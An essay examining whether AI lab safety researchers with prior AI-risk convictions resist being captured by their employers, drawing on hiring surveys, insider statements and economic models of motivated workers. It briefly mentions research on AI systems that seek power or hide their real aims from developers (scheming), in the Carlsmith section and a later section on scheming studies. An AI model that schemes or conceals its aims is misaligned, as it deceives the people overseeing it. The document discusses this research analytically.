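# Do Mission-Driven Researchers Keep AI Lab Safety Teams Independent?

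## What is the argument that safety staff resist capture because of who they are?

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general AI models. Each employs people to study or reduce the dangers of its own models. Such a group is usually called a safety team, though the label covers quite different work. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers intend. Other staff test new models for catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and others deal with everyday misuse such as fraud. Labs can also cite this work in public. When a researcher's resignation embarrassed Anthropic in September 2026, the company responded, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, by pointing to its tests for dangerous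 capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, a document on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

People who defend these teams often point to where the staff came from. The AI risk community is a network of researchers, funders, online forums and training programmes that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously before most of the industry did. It grew around organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, and it overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its outlook is unusual even among AI specialists. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry.

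Joe Carlsmith is a clear example of someone with a prior record of concern, meaning public writing, research or career choices that show worry about AI risk before the person joined a lab. He started working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in 2019, and published long reports on AI systems that might seek power or hide their aims from their developers. His views on the danger were therefore public before Anthropic paid him. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his move to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude.

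Critics answer that researchers who worry about AI still depend on the lab that employs them. The lab pays them, often partly in shares. It controls the models they study and the computers they need, and it has a say in what they publish. Even if nobody lies, work that makes the product easier to sell will get more support than work that would delay a launch or give regulators a reason to act. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) groups AI with other industries that have had a motive to distort evidence about their own harms, including carmakers that resisted safety rules by blaming drivers and pedestrians. It argues that the present safeguards of science are too weak to prevent a repeat. Three of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research. One objected to the common assumption that the labs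 must know what they are talking about because they have the best scientists.

### Four things an employer can bend

Capture, as the word is used here, is the bending of a person's beliefs, research topics, publications or decisions toward the employer's interests, knowingly or not. These four can come apart, as some made-up cases show:

- Belief: a researcher who once thought the race to build stronger models was reckless comes to think it acceptable so long as her own lab is ahead.
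- Choice of topic: a team studies how to make a model follow instructions, which customers want anyway, and never gets round to the harms the product does after release.
- Publication: a finished paper about a flaw in the current model sits in review until the next model has replaced it.
- Decisions: a safety lead approves a launch after a week of testing because the company has already announced the date.

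A lab could distort the second of these even if every individual paper were honest. It is also the kind that outsiders can most easily collect data on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted citations to research on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025 and found that corporate papers drew about 78 citations each, far more than academic ones. Companies were even more dominant in work on safety and reliability, mostly because of research on alignment and on testing models before release. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same pattern, with companies paying less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, and attributes it to the profit motive.

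That may be right, but conviction explains the pattern about as well as capture does. Someone who joined a lab because they feared uncontrollable AI would choose to work on alignment and pre-release testing without any pressure. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the same people would have worked on elsewhere, which citation counts can't show.

### The reply, link by link

Defenders reply that the critics have misjudged the people. Many lab safety researchers, they say, took their jobs because they thought the product might be disastrous, and people like that are hard to persuade otherwise. A chemist at a tobacco firm, by comparison, may have had no particular view about cigarettes before taking the job.

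Nobody seems to have set this reply out in full. It turns up in pieces, in blog posts and in answers to the charge that talk of AI risk is marketing. The following four-link version is a reconstruction:

1. The staff held their concerns before the lab hired them.
2. The concerns survive employment.
3. The staff speak or act on their concerns when this costs the employer something.
4. Their doing so changes company decisions, or keeps the published research honest.

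Most defences of the labs' sincerity bear on the first two. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes the best recent case for the first in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, where he writes that the leaders now sounding the alarm were giving "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". His main example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI and told a podcast that its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person on the way. This is strong evidence about a founder, but it may not hold for someone hired after several hundred others.

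Insiders have spoken publicly about the second link. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic caused the trouble in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two colleagues who stayed at the company and publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

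Marks's remark is the most interesting of these for the second link, because if a career in a lab wore the worry away, one would expect the opposite. But it is an impression rather than a count. Senior staff also haven't necessarily been there longest, and Anthropic may hire worried people into senior posts.

Evidence for one link in the argument does not establish the next. An essay from 2013 can show what its author thought then, but not what they think after several years among colleagues who believe the company is doing the right thing. Newcomers to any organisation tend to take on some of its beliefs and norms, a process sociologists call socialization.

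Safety staff who remain concerned about AI may still not voice that concern as criticism. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the risk community, describes the community's unwillingness to challenge powerful institutions directly, most visibly in "its lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can). The essay attributes this to a habit of strategic accommodation. If people could worry about AI for years and say little against the companies building it, sincerity alone is a poor predictor of dissent, and being paid by one of those companies is unlikely to make dissent easier.

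Whether speaking out changes anything is just as uncertain. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. Another was a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatures are evidence that many staff will put their names to a concern, but not that any lab held back a model as a result. Committed people can also lose. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than humans, and dissolved it in May 2024.

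Someone who gave each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, granted the links before it, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are only illustrative, and the fourth link is easier to satisfy than it looks because it has two halves. For example, a team might keep its papers honest while losing every argument about release dates. Still, even overwhelming evidence for the first link gives a reader little reason to believe the fourth.

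### Would a captured team reassure or alarm?

Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. The older expectation, taken from other industries, is that an in-house safety team will tend to find that the dangers are manageable and that the company is managing them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action, and draws a parallel with tobacco companies and public health research.

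Other critics expect exaggeration. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Alexander, who thinks all such theories are false, sorts them by supposed motive. One is hype, since an AI powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably also be capable of office work. Another is distraction, since press coverage of extinction leaves less room for discussing plagiarism or water use. He says the most popular theory is that the large companies want rules that allow only them to build the technology. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch also complains of distraction, but without alleging that it is deliberate. It objects that a focus on the survival of humanity looks neutral but draws attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to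 quantify.

The two expectations lead to opposite readings of the same event. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that commentators widely took the post for either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Because commentators disagree about whether it hurt or helped Anthropic, the post is a weak test of the third link, which requires harm to the employer. Criticism of a specific fault in a product already on sale would be a much clearer test.

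A long record of concern is good evidence against the charge that people invented the alarm because the company needed it. Amodei was arguing about superintelligence in 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed, which would be very odd if the charge were true of him. Alexander adds that experts with no stake in the labs worry too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This looks hard to reconcile with the 3% in the British survey, but the questions differ, and a person can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about something nearer. Alexander's argument is weaker when he counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as unaffiliated, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to give his warning.

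The record does not rule out a milder charge, that companies make use of an alarm they did not invent. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes this charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks can be real but still calls the warnings "part of that sell, intentional or not". Old essays cannot refute him, because he does not dispute that the warnings are sincere.

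The same record is much weaker evidence against the charge of reassurance, which concerns what happens after hiring. A researcher might join a lab worried and, over five years, come to see its precautions as adequate only because everyone around her does. Her early writing would look the same if she had kept her judgement intact, so it gives no reason to favour either explanation unless early conviction itself makes later capture less likely. That may be so, but it needs separate evidence. Her record could even make the reassurance more effective, because a regulator will more readily believe that a model is safe when the person vouching for it has a long history of concern than when a press officer does.

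The same person can also voice alarm and reassurance in the same week. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an uncomfortable statement for his employer. He also said he believed the company was trying its best and, City AM reported, stressed that the risk from current models remained low. He may well be right on every count. But a history of worry about superintelligence is no check on a researcher's judgement of this year's model or of their employer's good faith, and those are the judgements that critics of such reassurance distrust.

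The risk community is also a problematic baseline for measuring drift, because it may have drifted too. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies. If he is right, a researcher with a sincere record of concern could already have gone much of the way toward accommodating the companies before joining a lab.

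## Do lab safety staff come from the AI risk community, and which of its members join?

No frontier lab seems to publish where its safety staff worked before it hired them, or what they believed. Most of the available numbers come from organisations that train newcomers to the AI risk community and have tracked where their alumni went.

### Where the community's members go

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University have described how people move from the AI risk community into AI companies. They studied the community's "epistemic culture", its members' shared habits of forming and spreading beliefs. They looked at four places where this culture forms: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they did the work, says the community's members have spread through the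 tech industry, academia and policy organisations. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) mentions research on this culture in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*.

The Princeton group's paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk) and looks for a career that will reduce the risk. The student ends up building language models at a tech company and reads safety papers in the evenings. The group thinks many real careers look like this. If so, plenty of people from the AI risk community work at the labs outside the safety teams. But the group studied culture and did not count these people.

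In 2024 MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers for about three months, surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (ways to stop a model doing harm even if it has the wrong goals), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One (1.4%) was working on capabilities (making models more powerful). Two more alumni gave that answer but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Of these three, two were at Anthropic, working at least partly on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities.

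The survey gives no total for the labs. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, hoping to do useful alignment work and to build up "career capital, savings, etc." The headline figures count people like this together with people at small non-profits.

A later MATS survey, from 2025, does not fill the gap because its results don't show how many alumni the labs employ. MATS received responses from 123 alumni and broke down 106 of them by cohort. Across cohorts, the share under "frontier lab" ranges from 50% to 100% and the share under "AI safety org" from 83% to 100%, so the two categories must overlap heavily. In the latest cohort, with 18 respondents, the figures are 100% and 94%. MATS also warns that the survey was voluntary and drew mostly engaged and successful people.

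Wanting to join a lab does not guarantee a job there. MATS also followed up scholars who had stayed on for an extension after an earlier round, most of whom had been aiming for a frontier lab. About five months after the programme, it found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join such a lab and had done so. A third were doing independent research and 17% had no job yet.

The widest dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Its compiler checked their profiles partly by hand and partly with AI tools, and estimated that around 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That estimate leaves out the people on the safety teams, whom the argument is about. The compiler also calls the results directional, because deciding who "works in AI safety" took a lot of personal judgement.

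Having been a fellow is also only moderate evidence of conviction. Some fellows are plainly committed, since 30% of the alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have come for no stipend, when MATS had been paying $4,800 a month. But the fellowship has since become desirable for career reasons too, and a talented engineer who wants a job at Anthropic has a good reason to apply even without being worried about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a roughly twentyfold rise in applications over three years, and for summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied for around 120 places. For the experimental research track, MATS ranked candidates by a formula that gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. The first application form asks about motivation, but the formula doesn't include how worried a candidate is about AI.

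### What share of a lab's safety staff came from the community?

The first link depends on what share of the labs' safety staff came from the community. Even perfect alumni surveys wouldn't show this, because they measure what share of the community goes to work at the labs. A lab could fill its whole safety team by hiring 5% of the community, or hire half the community and still have a team made up mostly of other people.

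The size of the safety teams is uncertain because what counts as safety work is undefined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate, which Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. MATS alone has trained 446 people, so the AI risk community is large enough to have filled all of those posts, but counts of the wider field do little to show whether it did. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, as one reader pointed out, includes Google DeepMind but leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

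The most useful evidence is a list that someone who hires for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote from memory in an online discussion. It names 30 people at Anthropic who had earlier experience of technical safety work, usually several years of it. The writer expected to be wrong about two or so of them and thought there were probably another 30 or so less clear cases. If Olson's total is about right, Anthropic and DeepMind together had about 170 safety staff. Thirty people are about 18% of that total, and because some of the 170 worked at DeepMind, the share at Anthropic is presumably a good deal higher. This estimate is rough because a few people on the list, such as the co-founder Jared Kaplan, have jobs much wider than safety.

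Twenty-one of the 30 got their earlier experience on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other nine came from universities or non-profits. Someone who moves from OpenAI's safety team to Anthropic's has done safety work before, but for an employer with the same kind of commercial interest. To know whether their concern about AI risk came before any lab's influence, we would have to look at the job they held before OpenAI.

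The same discussion shows that the answer depends on what counts as coming from the safety community. The METR recruiter said that only two or three of METR's current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around the safety community for four to eight years. Both may be right, because the second participant was counting involvement more broadly, including summer fellowships, grantmaking and student groups. The defenders' argument is about conviction, so it needs something closer to this broader count, but involvement is harder to verify than employment and easier to define loosely.

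The share of staff who come from the AI risk community almost certainly differs between types of team. For trust and safety teams, which deal with everyday misuse, the only figure seems to be a forum commenter's guess that under 25% of staff are effective altruists. The same commenter, who has experience of safety projects, guessed over 80% for the least glamorous of those projects. The AI risk community also includes people who aren't effective altruists, so its share could be somewhat higher.

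Interviews suggest the same. In late 2025 MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that labs treat safety research and safety implementation as separate jobs. Implementation staff build safeguards into the product without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill these jobs mostly with engineers they already employ. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs, where specific expertise or "strong mission alignment" can help them. So the first link, between the AI risk community and lab safety staff, looks fairly strong for alignment research, at least at Anthropic, and weak for the people who decide in practice how a safeguard works in the released model. There seems to be no estimate for teams that test for catastrophic abilities.

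Fast growth tends to reduce the share of a team that comes from the community. Suppose a team of 20 has 16 community members. It grows to 100, and 20 of the 80 recruits come from the community. The number of community members rises from 16 to 36, but their share falls from 80% to 36%. Anyone who remembers the early team, or who mainly reads its senior members' blog posts, will overestimate how typical community members are of the whole team.

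The labs are growing. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, with the new posts mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Epoch AI found that over a year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These figures cover whole companies, and a safety team could grow more slowly and keep its character. But its members would then be a smaller minority among colleagues who joined for other reasons, and any internal recruits would come from those colleagues.

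### Which members join

People in the AI risk community agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about whether a company that builds it can also make things better. Those who think a lab does more good than harm are much more likely to apply to it, and those who think it does more harm than good mostly refuse to. This is self-selection, the sorting that results when people choose which employers to join, refuse or leave.

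Self-selection can strongly affect which members of the AI risk community join a lab. As a hypothetical example, suppose the community has 1,000 members and half of them are favourable to a certain lab. If 20% of the favourable half join, and 2% of the unfavourable half join, perhaps because they need the work or hope to change the lab, the lab gains 100 favourable recruits and 10 unfavourable ones. Its recruits from the community are then 91% favourable to it, though all of them may be deeply worried about AI. If only 30% of the community were favourable and the rates of joining were the same, 81% of the recruits would still be favourable.

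The lab's safety staff are a badly misleading sample of what worried experts think of it, even though the lab hasn't screened out critics or put pressure on anyone. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, gives a similar warning. It expects most lab staff who praise their employer's plans to be honest, but notes that "they are selected for their belief in the company's decisions".

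Employers also select who joins. In interviews by MATS, the dominant signal in hiring was having worked directly with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Transformer quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, as saying that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than a "random person from the internet". Senior researchers have an innocent reason to hire this way, since they have little time to supervise newcomers and need to avoid mistakes. Still, a team that hires its friends will probably get people who share its view of the company.

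The founding of Anthropic is the industry's best-known case of self-selection. In 2021 Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI after a dispute with its leadership and started a competitor that they said would put safety first. The split did not cleanly separate people who were worried about AI risk from those who were not. Apart from interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, most of OpenAI's alignment researchers at the time were on the seven-person Reflection team. Howie Lempel, looking back at the split, found that four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. He adds that this conclusion might change if one gave more weight to seniority, or counted people who had made OpenAI take the danger seriously without being technical safety researchers.

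The founders had not wanted to hold the technology back either. Amodei had led safety work at OpenAI and co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In the journalist Karen Hao's history of the company, he argues that OpenAI should make its language model bigger as fast as possible but not release it immediately. The founders seem to have believed that careful people should be at the front of the race, and to have doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were careful enough. Someone who thought nobody should be racing had no obvious reason to move from OpenAI to the new company.

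### The argument over joining

Members of the AI risk community have argued publicly for years about whether to take safety jobs at AI labs. Those who favor taking the jobs are more likely to join the labs than those who oppose it.

80,000 Hours takes the middle position. It published its advice on working at frontier labs in June 2023 and began revising it in May 2024, after a year of turmoil at OpenAI had made it more worried. It says that a lab's safety researchers may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than anyone outside, and that a responsible lab could set standards for the others or give a credible warning of danger. But it adds that most jobs at a lab mainly speed up the technology, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. It therefore recommends certain jobs in safety, security and policy, and advises against most others unless the applicant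 has great trust in the company's leaders. It also warns that some companies have nudged applicants for risk-reducing jobs toward other posts. People trained in alignment might end up on a pretraining team this way, though this is only a guess about the two in the MATS survey.

80,000 Hours' largest funder is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The charity discloses this connection in a footnote. Its advice hardly urges readers to join the labs, but people on the stricter side of the debate think it is far too friendly to the labs.

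Remmelt Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, though some, such as IT support and product management, had little to do with it. After nine months the charity had removed one of the jobs he had flagged, and he made the complaint public. He also objects to real safety jobs. In other industries, he argues, engineers make a machine safe by first narrowing down what it is for, where it will operate and who will use it. The labs want a product that anyone can use for anything, so their safety staff are always trying to catch up, and their role may be close to ceremonial. The company can still point to them to look responsible, head off stricter rules or attract more idealistic engineers.

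One reader replied that even a ceremonial post could be worth having, because worried people inside a lab can keep track of what it is doing. Colleagues who build the models may take the danger more seriously if they spend time with someone who fears it. Insiders can also record their objections in writing or become whistleblowers, and they are already in place if the company's politics change. Ellen accepted that whistleblowing would justify a good deal, but saw little sign of it and asked when it would happen if not now.

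Joe Rogero says he always answers "No" when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab. He worries that most of the safety work a lab supports either helps it keep building more powerful models or gives it an excuse to, while the hardest problems remain unsolved. He doesn't expect a lab to force safety researchers to build those models themselves, but human feedback training began as alignment research and then made chatbots marketable. He credits the labs with some landmark studies, but thinks one more researcher there would make little difference.

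Rogero is equally sceptical about influence from within. To steer a lab, he argues, a newcomer would have to win a senior position, avoid being captured on the way up, push the company against its commercial interests and survive the backlash for long enough to matter. A junior employee who plans to stay quiet and sound the alarm at the critical moment may never see the key information, can probably blow the whistle only once, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders. These are good reasons to expect little from any single recruit, but they are weaker against a large group acting together, since a company that could easily ignore one researcher might be hurt by losing fifty.

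Joe Carlsmith knew most of these objections when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, and he answered many of them in public. At Open Philanthropy he had joined and later led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might come, how large its effects would be and how badly it could go. He thought he was unusually well suited to designing Claude's character, and that he would learn a lot from working at an AI company after years of writing about them.

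He also said that the technology built by Anthropic and companies like it has a double-digit percentage chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species". He does not believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he thinks a wiser world would forbid all of these companies to try. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway.

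He joined Anthropic because he thought, without being sure, that working there might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He expects the company to do more good than harm, and he prefers the present situation to one without Anthropic, though not with much confidence. He believes Anthropic is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading lab can do, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results, but he is wary of counting on this when it would badly damage the company's business. He thinks the decision to work there depends on more than Anthropic's overall effect, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm, and he believes he knows people who are doing so at companies worse than Anthropic. He discussed the risks that the job would distort his views, that shares would give him a financial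 interest, and that he would be less free to publish, and accepted that some of each would remain.

Ellen and Rogero would agree with much of Carlsmith's account of the danger. They disagree with him about whether safety work at a lab reduces the risk more than it helps the lab along, and about what would happen if people like him stayed away. His case illustrates how people select themselves into lab jobs according to their views on working there, rather than how worried they are. Carlsmith thinks his new employer could play a part in human extinction, but he joined because he also thinks that working there may be the best way for him to help. People with similar fears who don't see lab work that way stayed out.

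Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith also believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person there, among both leadership and staff. He was guessing about the whole company, and its safety researchers may well be closer to his view. But his guess fits the idea that people as worried as he was are more common in the AI risk community than at Anthropic, which hires from it.

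### So many of them at one lab

Karnofsky made the same move before Carlsmith did. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic's technical staff that January to help craft its safety strategy. One forum commenter, who has kept spreadsheets on safety organisations, guesses that about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism now works at Anthropic. Another doubted the figure, especially if it was meant to include non-technical people. The estimate depends on the first commenter's own judgement of how much talent each person has, and it is again a share of the community, not of the lab's staff. Even a much lower figure would mean that a large part of the movement's expertise depends on one company.

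Carlsmith counts this concentration among the real arguments against his own decision. He says that when so many worried people work in one place, they may fall into groupthink, and others in the field may become less willing to criticise a company that employs their friends. If the company goes wrong, much of the field goes wrong with it. He also sees benefits in having many colleagues with the same focus, and he described himself as "biting the bullet" on making the concentration worse.

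Many of the people outside the labs who could check this work have the same background. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a field in which researchers, grantmakers and lab employees are often close friends, housemates or couples. The founder and several researchers of METR, an outside evaluator, came from frontier labs, and METR has also hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith.

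People acting in good faith can still all make the same mistake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This work tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Academic researchers on language have complained that newcomers to it sometimes rediscover existing methods because they pay too little attention to the established conferences. Hendrycks may be wrong about the method, but it is a bad sign if so many people chose it because the same few employers and funders liked it.

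Another group of researchers has made a similar complaint about studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers. They compare this work to attempts some fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most papers on scheming, they say, come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, and who may therefore be too quick to interpret ambiguous behaviour as scheming. If anything, this bias leans toward alarm, and it has nothing to do with pleasing an employer. But a lab that recruits from this group will get its bias along with its conviction, and the outside evaluators who might correct the bias often trained with the same people.

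## Why might earlier conviction protect a researcher from capture?

A researcher who feared AI before a lab hired her still has a manager, a salary and colleagues to get along with. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) quotes James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who studied government agencies and thought that when officials are free to choose, their choices reflect "the full array of incentives operating on them". Conviction is one of those incentives. Economists have modelled how it competes with the others, mostly with schools, hospitals and police forces in mind. Applying their models to AI labs takes some guesswork, but the models give defenders of safety teams a better argument than the usual appeal to sincerity.

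### Staff who share the mission

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, imagine an employer who wants a project to succeed but can't see how hard the employee works. Her effort, e, is also the probability of success, and it costs her e²/2. She gets a fixed wage, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. If she believes in the mission, success is also worth θ to her personally. On top of the wage she expects e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is largest when

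e = b + θ.

Belief and money are therefore interchangeable as sources of effort. If success is worth π to the employer, the employer chooses b to maximise (π − b)(b + θ), which gives

b = (π − θ)/2,

or no bonus at all if the employee cares at least as much as the employer does. Suppose π is 0.6. An employee who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and puts in effort of 0.3. One with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but puts in 0.4.

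Carpenter and Gong (2016) tested the idea in *Motivating Agents* by randomly assigning workers to organisations whose missions they shared or opposed. The organisations were the 2012 Obama and Romney campaigns, according to IZA's *How to motivate workers?* (2013). Those working for their own side were 27% more productive than people who didn't care much about either candidate, while those working for the other side were 43% less productive.

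For a safety team, much depends on which goal a researcher's motivation (θ) is tied to. A researcher may care a great deal about preventing a disaster and not at all about the next product launch. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer who only wants profit gets no benefit from anyone's convictions (θ = 0) and always has to offer a bonus. So a lab that wants its safety staff to hurry a launch along has to pay them to do it, because it can't rely on their goodwill. Their convictions create some resistance, but pay can overcome it. Carpenter and Gong found that performance pay worked mostly on mismatched workers, whose convictions should have held them back.

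Researchers who do share the company's mission are not obvious critics either. Besley and Ghatak show that when employers compete for staff, the only stable outcome is for people to work for employers who share their mission. This makes organisations more productive, but it also means that staff mostly agree with their employer. The model is about how much effort employees make, so it does not include employees who object.

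A more useful argument for the defenders comes from work that is hard to measure. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, supposes that the employer sees only a noisy signal of success, which is right with probability q. Effort becomes

e = b(2q − 1) + θ.

When q is 1/2, the signal is no better than a coin toss, so the bonus has no effect and people work only because of their own motivation, θ. A lot of safety research is similarly hard to judge. If a tester finds nothing alarming, her manager may not be able to tell whether the model is safe or she didn't look very hard. Besley and Ghatak (2018), in *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, conclude that differences in motivation put "a premium on selection of agents" in work of this kind. A lab that wanted good safety research would therefore be right to hire people who already cared about it.

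Ghatak makes a similar point about managers. Often only the manager on the spot knows whether a costly precaution is worth taking. A manager who cares only about profit can skip it every time and say that the circumstances didn't call for it. Choosing managers who believe in the mission is one way to address this. But Ghatak adds that a for-profit firm can impose the commercial choice, however motivated the manager is. Conviction therefore helps only when the firm leaves the decision to the manager.

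The company may still have a selfish reason to listen. With the bonus set as above, the employer's expected gain is (π + θ)²/4, minus the wage. A decision that raised π by 0.1 but lowered θ by 0.15, because it disgusted the staff, would leave the employer worse off. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public agencies resist change. They also show that an employer may do best with a compromise mission, halfway between its own ideal and the employee's, provided it can commit to it in advance. Otherwise it will choose its own ideal once the employee has been hired, and a safety policy that the company can rewrite later is a weak commitment.

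A lab could also exploit researchers' earlier conviction, getting a lot of hard work out of worried people by offering them a mission that only roughly matches theirs. In experiments reported in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, a charitable mission raised effort even when somebody else had picked the charity, and employers who did not care about the mission exploited workers who did.

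### Reviewers who are biased

Defenders of safety teams tend to present the staff as fair-minded. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that an organisation may do better with staff who are not. He considers officials who decide whether a client gets some benefit, and who vary in how much they sympathise with the client. An earlier version, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), gives the condition for hiring the most sympathetic official:

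β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀) ≥ 0.

Here β₁ is what the client gains from a correct decision when he deserves the benefit, and β₀ is what he gains from one when he doesn't. ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the chances that someone later corrects a mistake in each case. β₀ is negative for clients who want the benefit regardless, such as tax cheats, who want the inspector to be wrong. Heart patients only want surgery if they need it, so both β's are positive and the best doctor is the most caring one. If the condition fails, the employer should hire the official most hostile to the client, because she has the strongest motive to find out the truth.

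In a lab, the client could be the product team that wants a model approved for release. Suppose that approval is worth 1 to the team if the model is safe and 0.6 if it is dangerous, since an accident would hurt them too. Then β₁ = 1 and β₀ = −0.6. Suppose also that 60% of wrongful refusals are corrected, because the team complains about them, but only 20% of wrongful approvals are. The sum is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.08, so the lab should pick the most suspicious reviewer it can find. On these made-up numbers, someone who has written about AI catastrophe for ten years is a good choice because of her bias.

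This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for staffing safety teams from the AI risk community, but it rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the employer wants the right answer and minds both kinds of mistake equally, which may not be true of a chief executive who has promised investors a launch date. The second is that the employer sees the reviewer's evidence, so she can't hide or distort what she finds. If a lab's leaders can't check her evidence, they may get exaggeration along with the hard work.

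A lab that wants suspicious reviewers may attract sympathetic ones too. Prendergast's self-selection result applies when the employer can't see what applicants believe. If pay is low enough and opinions vary enough, the only applicants are the people most suspicious of the product team, who want to catch dangerous models, and those most sympathetic to it, who want to approve models with little scrutiny. The sympathetic apply partly because a stricter person would otherwise get the job. People in the middle don't care enough to apply. Above a certain wage, everyone applies, so the applicants' views match those of the labour force as a whole.

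A prior record of concern helps because it lets the employer see what an applicant believes. But a lab that can recognise the candidates most suspicious of it can also avoid hiring them.

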